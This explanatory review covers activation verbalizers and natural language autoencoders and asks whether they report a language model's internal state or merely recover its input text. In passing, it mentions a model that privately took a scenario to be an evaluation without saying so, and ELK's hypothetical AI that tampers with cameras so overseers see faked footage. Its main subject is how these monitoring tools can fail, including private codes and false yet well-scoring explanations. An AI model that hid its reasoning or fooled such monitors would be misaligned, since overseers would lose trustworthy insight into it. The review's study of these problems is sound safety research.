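# Testing whether activation verbalizers read a model's internal state or only its input text

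## What is an activation verbalizer, and what else might it be doing?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in the internal activations of another language model, the target model, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary language. Activations are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly, and the target model's written output may leave out things an auditor wants to know, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which a verbalizer's descriptions pointed to cases where the model took a scenario to be an evaluation but wrote nothing about it.

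But activations also carry the text the target model has just read. A verbalizer that recovers this text can answer most questions from the text alone, as any attentive reader could, and its answers look the same as reports on the target model's internal state. Telling the two apart takes experiments designed for that purpose, and understanding what those experiments must rule out requires knowing how verbalizers work and what their training rewards.

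### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3-8B, a small open model that recurs in this literature, has 32. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the process out compactly. With x for the tokens and h(ℓ) for the vectors after layer ℓ, it runs:

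- h(0) = E·x
- m(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))
- h(ℓ) = m(ℓ) + MLP(m(ℓ))
- next-token probabilities = softmax(P·h(L)), where L is the last layer

The matrix E supplies each token's starting vector. The attention step brings information to each position from the positions before it, and the MLP, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already at that position, so the vector is a running sum. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and "activation" here means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position.

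The text gets into this vector in two ways. A token's starting vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and attention can carry traces of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the top of a conversation) to a position hundreds of words later.

### Patching an activation into another prompt

The simplest verbalizer is an ordinary language model that needs no extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A researcher runs the target model on some text and saves one activation, then starts a second run on a prompt that invites an explanation, such as "Tell me facts about X". When that run reaches a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the vector at X with the saved activation, a step called patching, then lets the computation continue and reads the output. The second run can also use a different model,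 with a learned map to convert the activation into that model's format.

Chen and colleagues use a similar method but ask for a summary. They put five copies of a placeholder token where the user's message would go, overwrite the activations of all five at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, and let the model continue a reply that begins with a promise to summarize the message.

In one example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the saved activation comes from the last token of "Alexander the Great". As they take it from later layers, the output changes from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. This may show the target model working out whom the name refers to. But roughly the same outputs would appear if the early activation held little beyond the word "Great" and the second run completed the phrase using what the model learned in training.

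Without training, there are no labels to cause problems, but the second run can draw on everything the model knows. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede that the layers after the patch can add information that the activation did not hold. They guarantee only that nothing more from the original prompt can enter once the activation is detached from it, and the activation keeps whatever it had already taken from that prompt.

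Chen and colleagues try to measure how much the verbalizer adds by itself. For each word of the output, they take the probability of that word given the prompt, the preceding output and the activation, and subtract its probability without the activation. If the output reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the name should score high, and the rest should score low if it follows from the name. This is a sensible way to filter out the verbalizer's own continuations, but it doesn't filter out text recovery, because a name in the input would score high whether or not the target model was using it.

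### Training a model to answer questions

Untrained patching is brittle, partly because a mid-layer activation differs from the vectors a model normally processes near its input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore train the verbalizer. Their data combine an instruction, called the control ("Imagine you are a pirate"), with an ordinary request, called the stimulus ("What color is the sky?"). They save the target model's activations at layer 15, patch them into a copy of the same model near its input, and train the copy to answer questions such as how the assistant will speak.

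OpenAI's o1 wrote the answers after reading the control. It also wrote the dialogues, including the assistant's replies, because Pan and colleagues found that it followed the controls better than Llama, the target model. So if Llama would have ignored the instruction and answered in its usual style, the label would still describe a pirate. In more than half of the examples (8,703 of 16,732), the control supplies information, such as a story about space, and the questions are about that information rather than behaviour.

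Pan and colleagues note that a verbalizer given activations from the whole prompt may take a shortcut and read the words of the control directly from the residual stream. In some of the examples, they therefore withhold the control's activations and supply only those from the stimulus, which retain some signal from the control through attention. This blocks the shortcut, but the remaining signal could be either the persona the target model has adopted or the wording of the instruction.

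Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled the approach up to about a million examples. An activation oracle is a verbalizer fine-tuned to answer arbitrary questions about injected activations. Its prompt names the layer, gives one placeholder (a question mark) per activation, and ends with the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

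h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model. The training data have the following make-up.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle must produce | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens before or after the activations | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a sentence is positive | Seven existing labelled datasets |
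| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | An answer about the assistant's persona or instructions | The data of Pan and colleagues |

In half of the context-prediction examples, the oracle has to predict the preceding words, which trains it to recover text. The tokens it predicts never overlap with the tokens that supplied the activations, so it cannot simply copy, but it still has to produce the surrounding text. In the other half, it has to predict the following words, and the correct answer is the actual continuation of the web page or chat log, whatever the target model expected. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that predicting the continuation of ordinary web text mainly requires knowing the prior text, and not much about what the model is thinking.

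The classification labels are also properties of the text, such as its sentiment, its tense, or whether one sentence follows from another. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle can solve many of these tasks by text recovery when it receives activations from a long stretch of text, so they give it only one activation in two thirds of the classification examples. This makes text recovery harder, but the labels are still properties of the text.

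Bauer and colleagues argue that Pan and colleagues' questions often have answers that are hard to get from the activations, so training on them encourages little beyond text recovery, and perhaps guessing. They instead base questions on the target model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, with instructions to make it hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. The training labels therefore record something the target model went on to do, which is an improvement. But the method relies on Sonnet to judge whether a question is hard to answer from the text, and a good reader can often guess where a line of reasoning is heading.

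### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes an activation without being given a question about it. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation h and writes a description z of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only z and produces R(z), an estimate of h. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

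The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from guessing the average activation every time. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The finished NLAs for the Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Much of the method's appeal is that its loss uses no labels. But a fresh copy of the target model outputs nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training needs a warm start, which does use labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a short analysis of each. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce that analysis from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the analysis. This warm start alone brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

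The researchers prompted Opus to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Opus wrote that the dynasty's name needs completing and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. Opus saw no activations, so its analysis is a good reader's guess at what a language model would have in mind, and the verbalizer first learns to make such guesses. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They report that the style of Opus's summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through all the later training.

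The later training could in principle remove the content of those guesses, since only descriptions that help rebuild the activation earn reward. But describing the input text also helps rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that the descriptions sometimes quote the input verbatim. They argue that the descriptions cannot copy the whole input, because it is longer than the 500 tokens a description may use. A paraphrase can fit within that limit, though, and the reconstructor seems well suited to turning a paraphrase of a passage into something close to the activation the passage produced, because it begins as the target model's own lower layers.

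### What the labels reward

Except in the NLA's reconstruction stage and the newer data of Bauer and colleagues, every label so far depends only on the text t around the activation. The label, g(t), may be o1's answer, the neighbouring words, or Opus's analysis. The loss is lower when the output matches g(t), so a verbalizer that recovers t from the activation and imitates g does as well as any verbalizer can. One that reads and reports the target model's state s does equally well where s and g(t) agree, but worse where they differ.

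The labels are useful because they usually match the target model's internal state. For example, a model instructed to act like a pirate generally does. But the two can differ, as with the true-or-false statements in the oracle's classification data. If the target model represents a false statement as true, the label is still "No" because the statement is false, and an oracle that faithfully reported the model's belief would be marked wrong.

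None of this proves that verbalizers have learned to read only the input text. The loss scores a verbalizer's outputs however it produces them, so a good training score doesn't show which information it used. When a single activation has to represent a long prompt, a compact trace of "speaking as a pirate" may well be easier to detect than the exact words of an instruction 200 tokens earlier, and training would then favour reading the state. Finding out which of these a trained verbalizer does requires experiments.

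### Rival accounts of a correct answer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, give the example of a prompt that mentions someone named Alice. When asked which country Alice comes from, the verbalizer answers correctly, but the correct answer alone doesn't show how the verbalizer arrived at it.

The verbalizer may have read the target model's state. In that case, the target model associates Alice with a country, the activation contains that association, and the verbalizer put it into words. Li and colleagues call such information privileged, meaning you can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by prompting the model and reading its replies.

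Another possibility is text inversion, in which the verbalizer recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text alone. If the prompt gave Alice's country, this is enough to answer a question about it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language, and describes it as answering without using the activation at all. Strictly, the verbalizer does use the activation, but only as a source of words. Because attention moves information forward, the verbalizer may be able to recover an instruction at the top of the conversation from an activation over the last token. A test that keeps the answer out of the nearest few tokens therefore rules out only the inversion of nearby text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model only to rebuild inputs from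 activations. It did so with high fidelity from a whole layer's activations for the passage, and less well from a single activation.

The verbalizer may also rely on its own knowledge. It is a language model and may have learned in training where Alice comes from, in which case it needs only her name from the activation. Sometimes it needs even less, because the question reveals the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a conversation in which Opus 4.6 began to answer an English-speaking user in Russian. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian could guess "yes" from the question, whereas an NLA gets no question to guess from. When the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, the two share nearly all their knowledge, so we cannot tell from a correct answer which model's knowledge it came from. Li and colleagues found that on one common benchmark,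 a model that saw only the text and the question did about as well as the verbalizers.

A single answer can easily combine these routes, taking the name from inversion and the country from the verbalizer's own knowledge. A verbalizer can also mix state reading with invention. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work describes a target model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to guess demographics might read those facts correctly, draw the conclusion itself, and report it as the target model's belief. That report would be wrong about what the target model had concluded, even though the facts behind it all came from the model's state.

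### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI alignment theory, described a more troublesome rival before most of these methods existed. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted the footage.

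So the designers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, but two quite different reporters fit those labels.

The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. On the training cases, where people judge correctly, the two give identical answers and so have identical loss. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

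The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when appearances mislead. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, compares two worlds with the same predicted footage. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

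The vault example closely parallels verbalizers. The text corresponds to the footage, the target model's activations correspond to the predictor's internal computation, and o1 or Claude provides the labels that people provided. Training a verbalizer on those answers likewise rewards it for reproducing a reader's judgement.

A human simulator differs from a text inverter even when people have seen all the relevant text. In the vault example, people see the action sequence that hacks the camera but cannot follow it. A capable text inverter that recovered the sequence might infer from it that the footage will be fake, and say so. A human simulator would still answer that the diamond is safe, because a person would think so. Text inversion is limited by how much text the verbalizer can recover and how well it reasons about that text, while a human simulator's answers are limited by what people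 would believe, however much else the verbalizer can read.

A human simulator doesn't need to recover the input's wording. A model that has learned to predict human writing plausibly represents in its activations what an ordinary reader would make of the input, and a verbalizer could read that directly. Its answers would then depend on the target model's internal state and would pass a test that rules out text inversion, but they would still report what people would believe instead of what the target model believes.

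## Why do good benchmark and reconstruction scores not settle the question?

Verbalizers do well on question-answering benchmarks, and NLA explanations contain enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation. But a verbalizer that recovered only the input text could also do well on both measures.

### Answering without the activations

Developers have often tested verbalizers on simple facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency, and the dollar. The target model reads a short text containing the subject, and the verbalizer has to name the object from the activations. Li and colleagues repeated six of these tasks and added a text-only baseline, in which the same model gets the text and the question but no activations.

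They tested Pan and colleagues' trained verbalizer, which receives the activations of every token at one layer, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues' untrained method, Patchscopes, which receives a single activation. The table gives the accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in every role. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Llama answered using text that another model had reconstructed from the activations.

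| Task | Items | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country's food | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
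| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, text alone ties with the trained verbalizer and scores far higher than Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, another small open model, text alone scores 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The tie on Llama depends on weighting each task equally. The trained verbalizer did significantly better on both athlete tasks, which contain two thirds of the items, so it leads by about 0.71 to 0.66 if we weight the average by items instead. On Ministral, though, text alone did better on athletes' sports, so this advantage doesn't seem to be general.

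Li and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a verbalizer with access to privileged information should have beaten the baseline. The baseline is a copy of the target model and shares its knowledge. A direct translator that faithfully reported what the target model associates with the United States would therefore give the same answer as the baseline, "dollar", and score about the same. A human simulator would too, since "dollar" is what an informed person would say. These tasks therefore can't provide evidence that verbalizers read internal state, but the tie doesn't show that they fail to.

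Using a different model as the verbalizer would help separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, accuracy on the six tasks fell to between 0.00 and 0.20. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

### How the scoring rules affect the comparison

An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens. This rule puts the text-only baseline at a disadvantage, because a chat model may use up those tokens on a preamble, whereas the trained verbalizer has learned to answer briefly.

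The researchers score Patchscopes by a more generous rule. They patch the activation into each of Llama's 32 layers in turn and count the item as correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. When they patched the layer 15 activation into the first layer only, accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.16, depending on the task. So even the modest 0.38 in the table overstates how well the method works.

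That figure is also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran their released code one job at a time instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, the Patchscopes average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The higher average is still well below the score from text alone, but small differences between Patchscopes scores deserve little weight if the way jobs are run can change the average by 0.11.

### When text alone does worse

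Some benchmarks are harder to answer from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for things that a small model, Qwen3-8B, might represent but be unable to report: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen about each in 32 wordings, showing it either the document or NLA explanations of four to eight activations from random points in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

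This is better evidence than a tie, because Qwen got something from the explanations that it had failed to get by reading the documents. But text inversion could still explain the result. The NLA's warm start trains the verbalizer to comment on things like genre and style, so it may recover an eighteenth-century sentence from the activation and recognize it as such, even though Qwen without that training does not. The information was certainly in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen was with the explanations. When a verbalizer beats a text-only baseline that uses a weaker reader, the result may therefore show only that the verbalizer is better at interpreting text.

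Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the five evaluations they use to track NLAs during training. They expect a language model given the full input to score high on all five, so they use the evaluations to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that NLAs reveal information that isn't in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether something the text doesn't contain could be worked out from an NLA's explanation. Qwen answered a multiple-choice question after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the explanation whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training. As a possible reason, Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 result by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting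 whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

### Rebuilding the text before answering

A text-only baseline receives the exact input, but a verbalizer does not. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations hold enough of the text to make text inversion a realistic explanation. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct each passage from its layer-15 activations. They used this model to reconstruct the fact-extraction texts, which were not in its training data, and gave each reconstructed text and its question to a Llama model that received no activations.

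With the activations of every token, the inversion was almost perfect, scoring 95 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers from the rebuilt text (last column of the table) are therefore nearly as accurate as answers from the original. They are more accurate than the trained verbalizer's answers on four of the six tasks and 0.08 less accurate on the two athlete tasks.

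Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an answering model on Pan and colleagues' questions, giving it text instead of activations. This model should have caught up with the verbalizer on the athlete tasks if brief answers explained the verbalizer's lead, but it scored only 0.39 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary Llama. The verbalizer's lead there may come from something it reads from the activations or from some other effect of training on them.

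A single activation gives a much poorer copy of the text. The best inverter here, built on the small model T5-Base, had a BLEU score of 13. Given the activation for "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", it wrote "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the kind of event and the year but names the wrong stadium. Answers based on such text still averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes with its 32 attempts and about 0.1 with one.

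Such garbled text gives the right answer surprisingly often. Some answers may be lucky guesses from a small set of sports or currencies. But the target model may also have begun to work out the answer, so that the activation contains it or something close to it. The inverter may then have put some of this into the rebuilt text. Li and colleagues think this unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the text exactly. However, an inverter that can't recover a name has to write something in its place, and whatever else the activation contains could influence what it writes. The single-activation result may therefore mix text inversion with state reading. The result with all activations largely avoids this problem, because the rebuilt text is nearly identical to the original.

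*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses an inverter as the verbalizer. The inverter was trained only to rebuild the source text, with no information about which parts would matter for later questions. It scored 0.411 overall, against 0.433 and 0.516 for two verbalizers trained on question answering. The stronger of these may have scored higher because it read some of the target model's state, or because question training taught it which parts of the text to extract. In a separate comparison on Llama's activations, further training raised a small inverter's score from 0.348 to 0.409, above the 0.374 of a question-trained verbalizer of the same size.

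These experiments show that text inversion could account for most of a verbalizer's score on such questions. They don't show that any particular verbalizer relies on inversion, because a separate inverter's success is weak evidence about how another model works.

### Rebuilding the activation from the explanation

NLAs offer a check that needs no questions and no answer key, the fraction of variance explained. For an activation h and its reconstruction R(z), the formula is:

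FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many activations. If the reconstructions' squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing h̄, the score is 0.7.

The reconstruction scores for the Claude models are high enough to show that the explanations depend on the activation. If the verbalizer ignored the activation and wrote only from its own knowledge, the reconstructor would have nothing to work with, and the score would be around 0.

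But the input text is also information from the activation, and it is close to ideal for reconstruction. The target model computes the activation h from the text t by a fixed procedure, h = f(t), which the reconstructor can carry out from the start. If the verbalizer wrote out t word for word, the reconstructor would only have to repeat this computation, with some adjustment for the prompt around the explanation. The score could then be close to 1, even though an auditor would learn nothing that wasn't in the transcript.

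Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this failure input inversion. The 500-token limit allows only partial copying, and they suggest that describing the model's internal processing may help the reconstruction more than quoting the input does. They also concede that enough optimization could still produce full-scale copying.

A good reconstruction score may depend on only a small part of the explanation. A typical explanation from a smaller NLA has three paragraphs, the last of which describes the final token. Deleting that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two makes little difference. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used only the last paragraph scored 0.67, against 0.70 for an ordinary one. A five-hundred-token explanation has enough room to quote the last few words of the input and name its topic.

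Training for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, and all their evaluation scores rose over the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to reveal a book's period or to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen was solving without written working. Other scores, such as the one for recovering a secret word, kept rising for most of training. Bazzani and Mossing note that repeating the context verbatim is a degenerate solution to the training objective, and suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstruction.

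### An NLA trained from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, training for reconstruction should correct a verbalizer that starts out writing false ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's published code. For the warm start, they told Claude to identify the features a language model would use to predict the next word, as usual, but then to write something related but false. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

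After the warm start, this NLA explained only 0.33 of the variance, against 0.61 for a control with normal descriptions. But reinforcement learning closed most of the gap, bringing the scores to 0.68 and 0.70.

The explanations remained false. The researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 check each claim against the passage, with partial credit. The NLA that started with false explanations earned 0.7% of the possible credit. The control earned 7.6%, roughly ten times as much, but their reconstruction scores differed by only 0.02.

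However, the control's own accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares a bad NLA with a worse one. It also used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate (64% on themes and about a quarter on specific details), yet its reconstruction score is lower, at 0.61. Scores for different models are only loosely comparable, but this is another sign that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate claims.

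A claim that is false about the passage could still be true about the target model's state, for example if the model represented the passage incorrectly. But it's hard to believe this explains 99% of the claims.

Reinforcement learning can remove some kinds of useless text. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same in every explanation uses up tokens without helping to identify the activation. But a false claim that varies with the passage can help identify it, and in that case the training doesn't penalize the claim. For example, the mention of Portuguese fishing villages is wrong, but it still suggests a traditional craft.

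Claude also almost always quoted the passage's final words correctly, even when it invented the rest. Much of the 0.68 score may come from these quotations and so reflect text recovery.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to pick out an activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine an explanation with two claims: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, so the score could be just as high if the claim about softening bad news were missing or wrong, even though that is the claim an auditor cares about. A human reader would also guess that claim from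 the words, so a human simulator could supply it.

The example assumes that the claim about the model's purpose adds nothing to the reconstruction, which won't always be the case. Šekrst and Geld accept that such claims can affect the reconstruction, but point out that any claim that moves it in the right direction raises the score, whether or not the claim is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstructor responds to truth. They deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the context worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that a measure of truth should treat all false claims alike, and that you'd expect this pattern if the reconstructor rewarded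 closeness to the context. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the result doesn't show whether the reconstructor responds to the truth of claims about the model's reasoning.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the argument on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It ran several candidate explanations through the reconstructor and checked which one produced the vector closest in direction to the real activation. When the alternatives were explanations of activations from other conversations, the correct explanation produced the closest vector in all 320 comparisons.

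Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in each explanation, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A second model checked that the meaning had changed, and the new claim had to be absent from the conversation. The original explanation beat the altered one 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Changing two or four claims didn't clearly raise the original's win rate.

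The geometry explains why one false claim matters so little. The reconstruction from the original explanation is already about 22° away from the true activation. Changing one word moves it by 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. For a move at exactly a right angle, the new error θ satisfies

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives θ ≈ 22.06°. The error grows by only about 0.06°, in line with what Denamganaï measured. Rewording the explanation lightly without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78°. A true explanation in new words therefore did more damage to the reconstruction than a false one in nearly the same words.

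The 60.2% figure has an important weakness, though, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. In the false-start experiment, over 90% of the claims from an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B NLA were implausible. If the released NLA has a similar problem, many of these comparisons are between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would do little better than chance. This problem doesn't affect a related finding. The altered explanations identified their own activation from among 40 about 95% of the time, as often as the originals did, so an explanation's claims can change without making it worse at identifying the activation.

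*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much individual claims affect the score, using a larger sample, also from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where a mismatched activation scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. That figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the explanations left the score mostly intact, while masking their content words lowered it sharply, so the score seems to depend on the gist of the passage.

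Many of the specific details may not have been in the activation. Simple linear decoders trained on the activations were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist. This counts against a verbalizer being able to recover the whole text from one activation, but the gist is still information about the text.

### Private codes

An explanation can also help the reconstructor while misleading a human reader. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they may develop a private code in which words lose their ordinary meaning. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "mirror" into the activation for a lamp, so the explanation would score well even though it is false.

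Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï found much the same when a model outside the trained pair rewrote the explanations. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation of a different activation would have. About 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% of that distance, for reasons that weren't apparent from reading them.

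These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or punctuation. But a faithful paraphrase preserves false statements along with true ones. If the verbalizer writes "mirror" to mean a lamp, the French translation will still mention a mirror, and a reconstructor that handles French well may produce the activation for a lamp.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A template with blanks generated each text, so the correct content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer wrote false words that the reconstruction depended on. In one scenario, the code filled a blank that the target model had not yet reached when it produced the activation, so the verbalizer's words could not have reported that blank's value.

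To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Changing the coded words lowered the score in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims still affected the score. This result comes from toy models. The released Qwen NLA depends only weakly on specific claims, but Dingeto attributes this to details missing from its activations rather than to codes.

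An independent reconstructor is a better test for private codes than paraphrasing, because it wouldn't have learned the private meaning of a false word. But it wouldn't expose text inversion. A verbalizer that quoted the input accurately would be using words in their ordinary sense, so an independent reconstructor could use the quotation as well as the original one could.

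## What must a test change to separate state from text?

Everything in a target model's activations comes from the text it has read and from its weights, the numbers set by training. If x is the full input and W the weights, the activation is

h = f(x, W)

and a second run on the same input gives the same h, apart from rounding errors. This holds even when a model picks its words at random, because each word it picks becomes part of x for the next step.

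Researchers were searching the vectors of BERT, an earlier language model, for grammatical information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that these vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, provided different sentences never produce exactly the same vectors. Let S be a sentence, R its vectors and T a property such as each word's part of speech. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. Processing S into R can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Under the paper's condition, you can in principle recover S from R, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) as well, and the two are equal.

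Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share the same vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved something similar for the kind of model verbalizers usually read. Different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one, unless someone engineers the weights or rounds the numbers coarsely. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activation matches. The algorithm needs the activations from every position, though, and they leave efficient recovery from a single activation to future work. So one activation may identify the whole prompt in principle, while a verbalizer can extract only a rough version of it.

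A reader with both the text x and the weights W could run the target model and obtain every activation, so no test can show that activations contain more information than the text and weights together. A test can only show that a verbalizer gets more information from the activations than some specified reader gets from the text.

### More than which reader?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to define information relative to a reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods the reader can use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can reach, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

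- H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted version hold the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but most readers can use only the decrypted one. A target model's layers may likewise turn a text into a form that makes some answers much easier to read.

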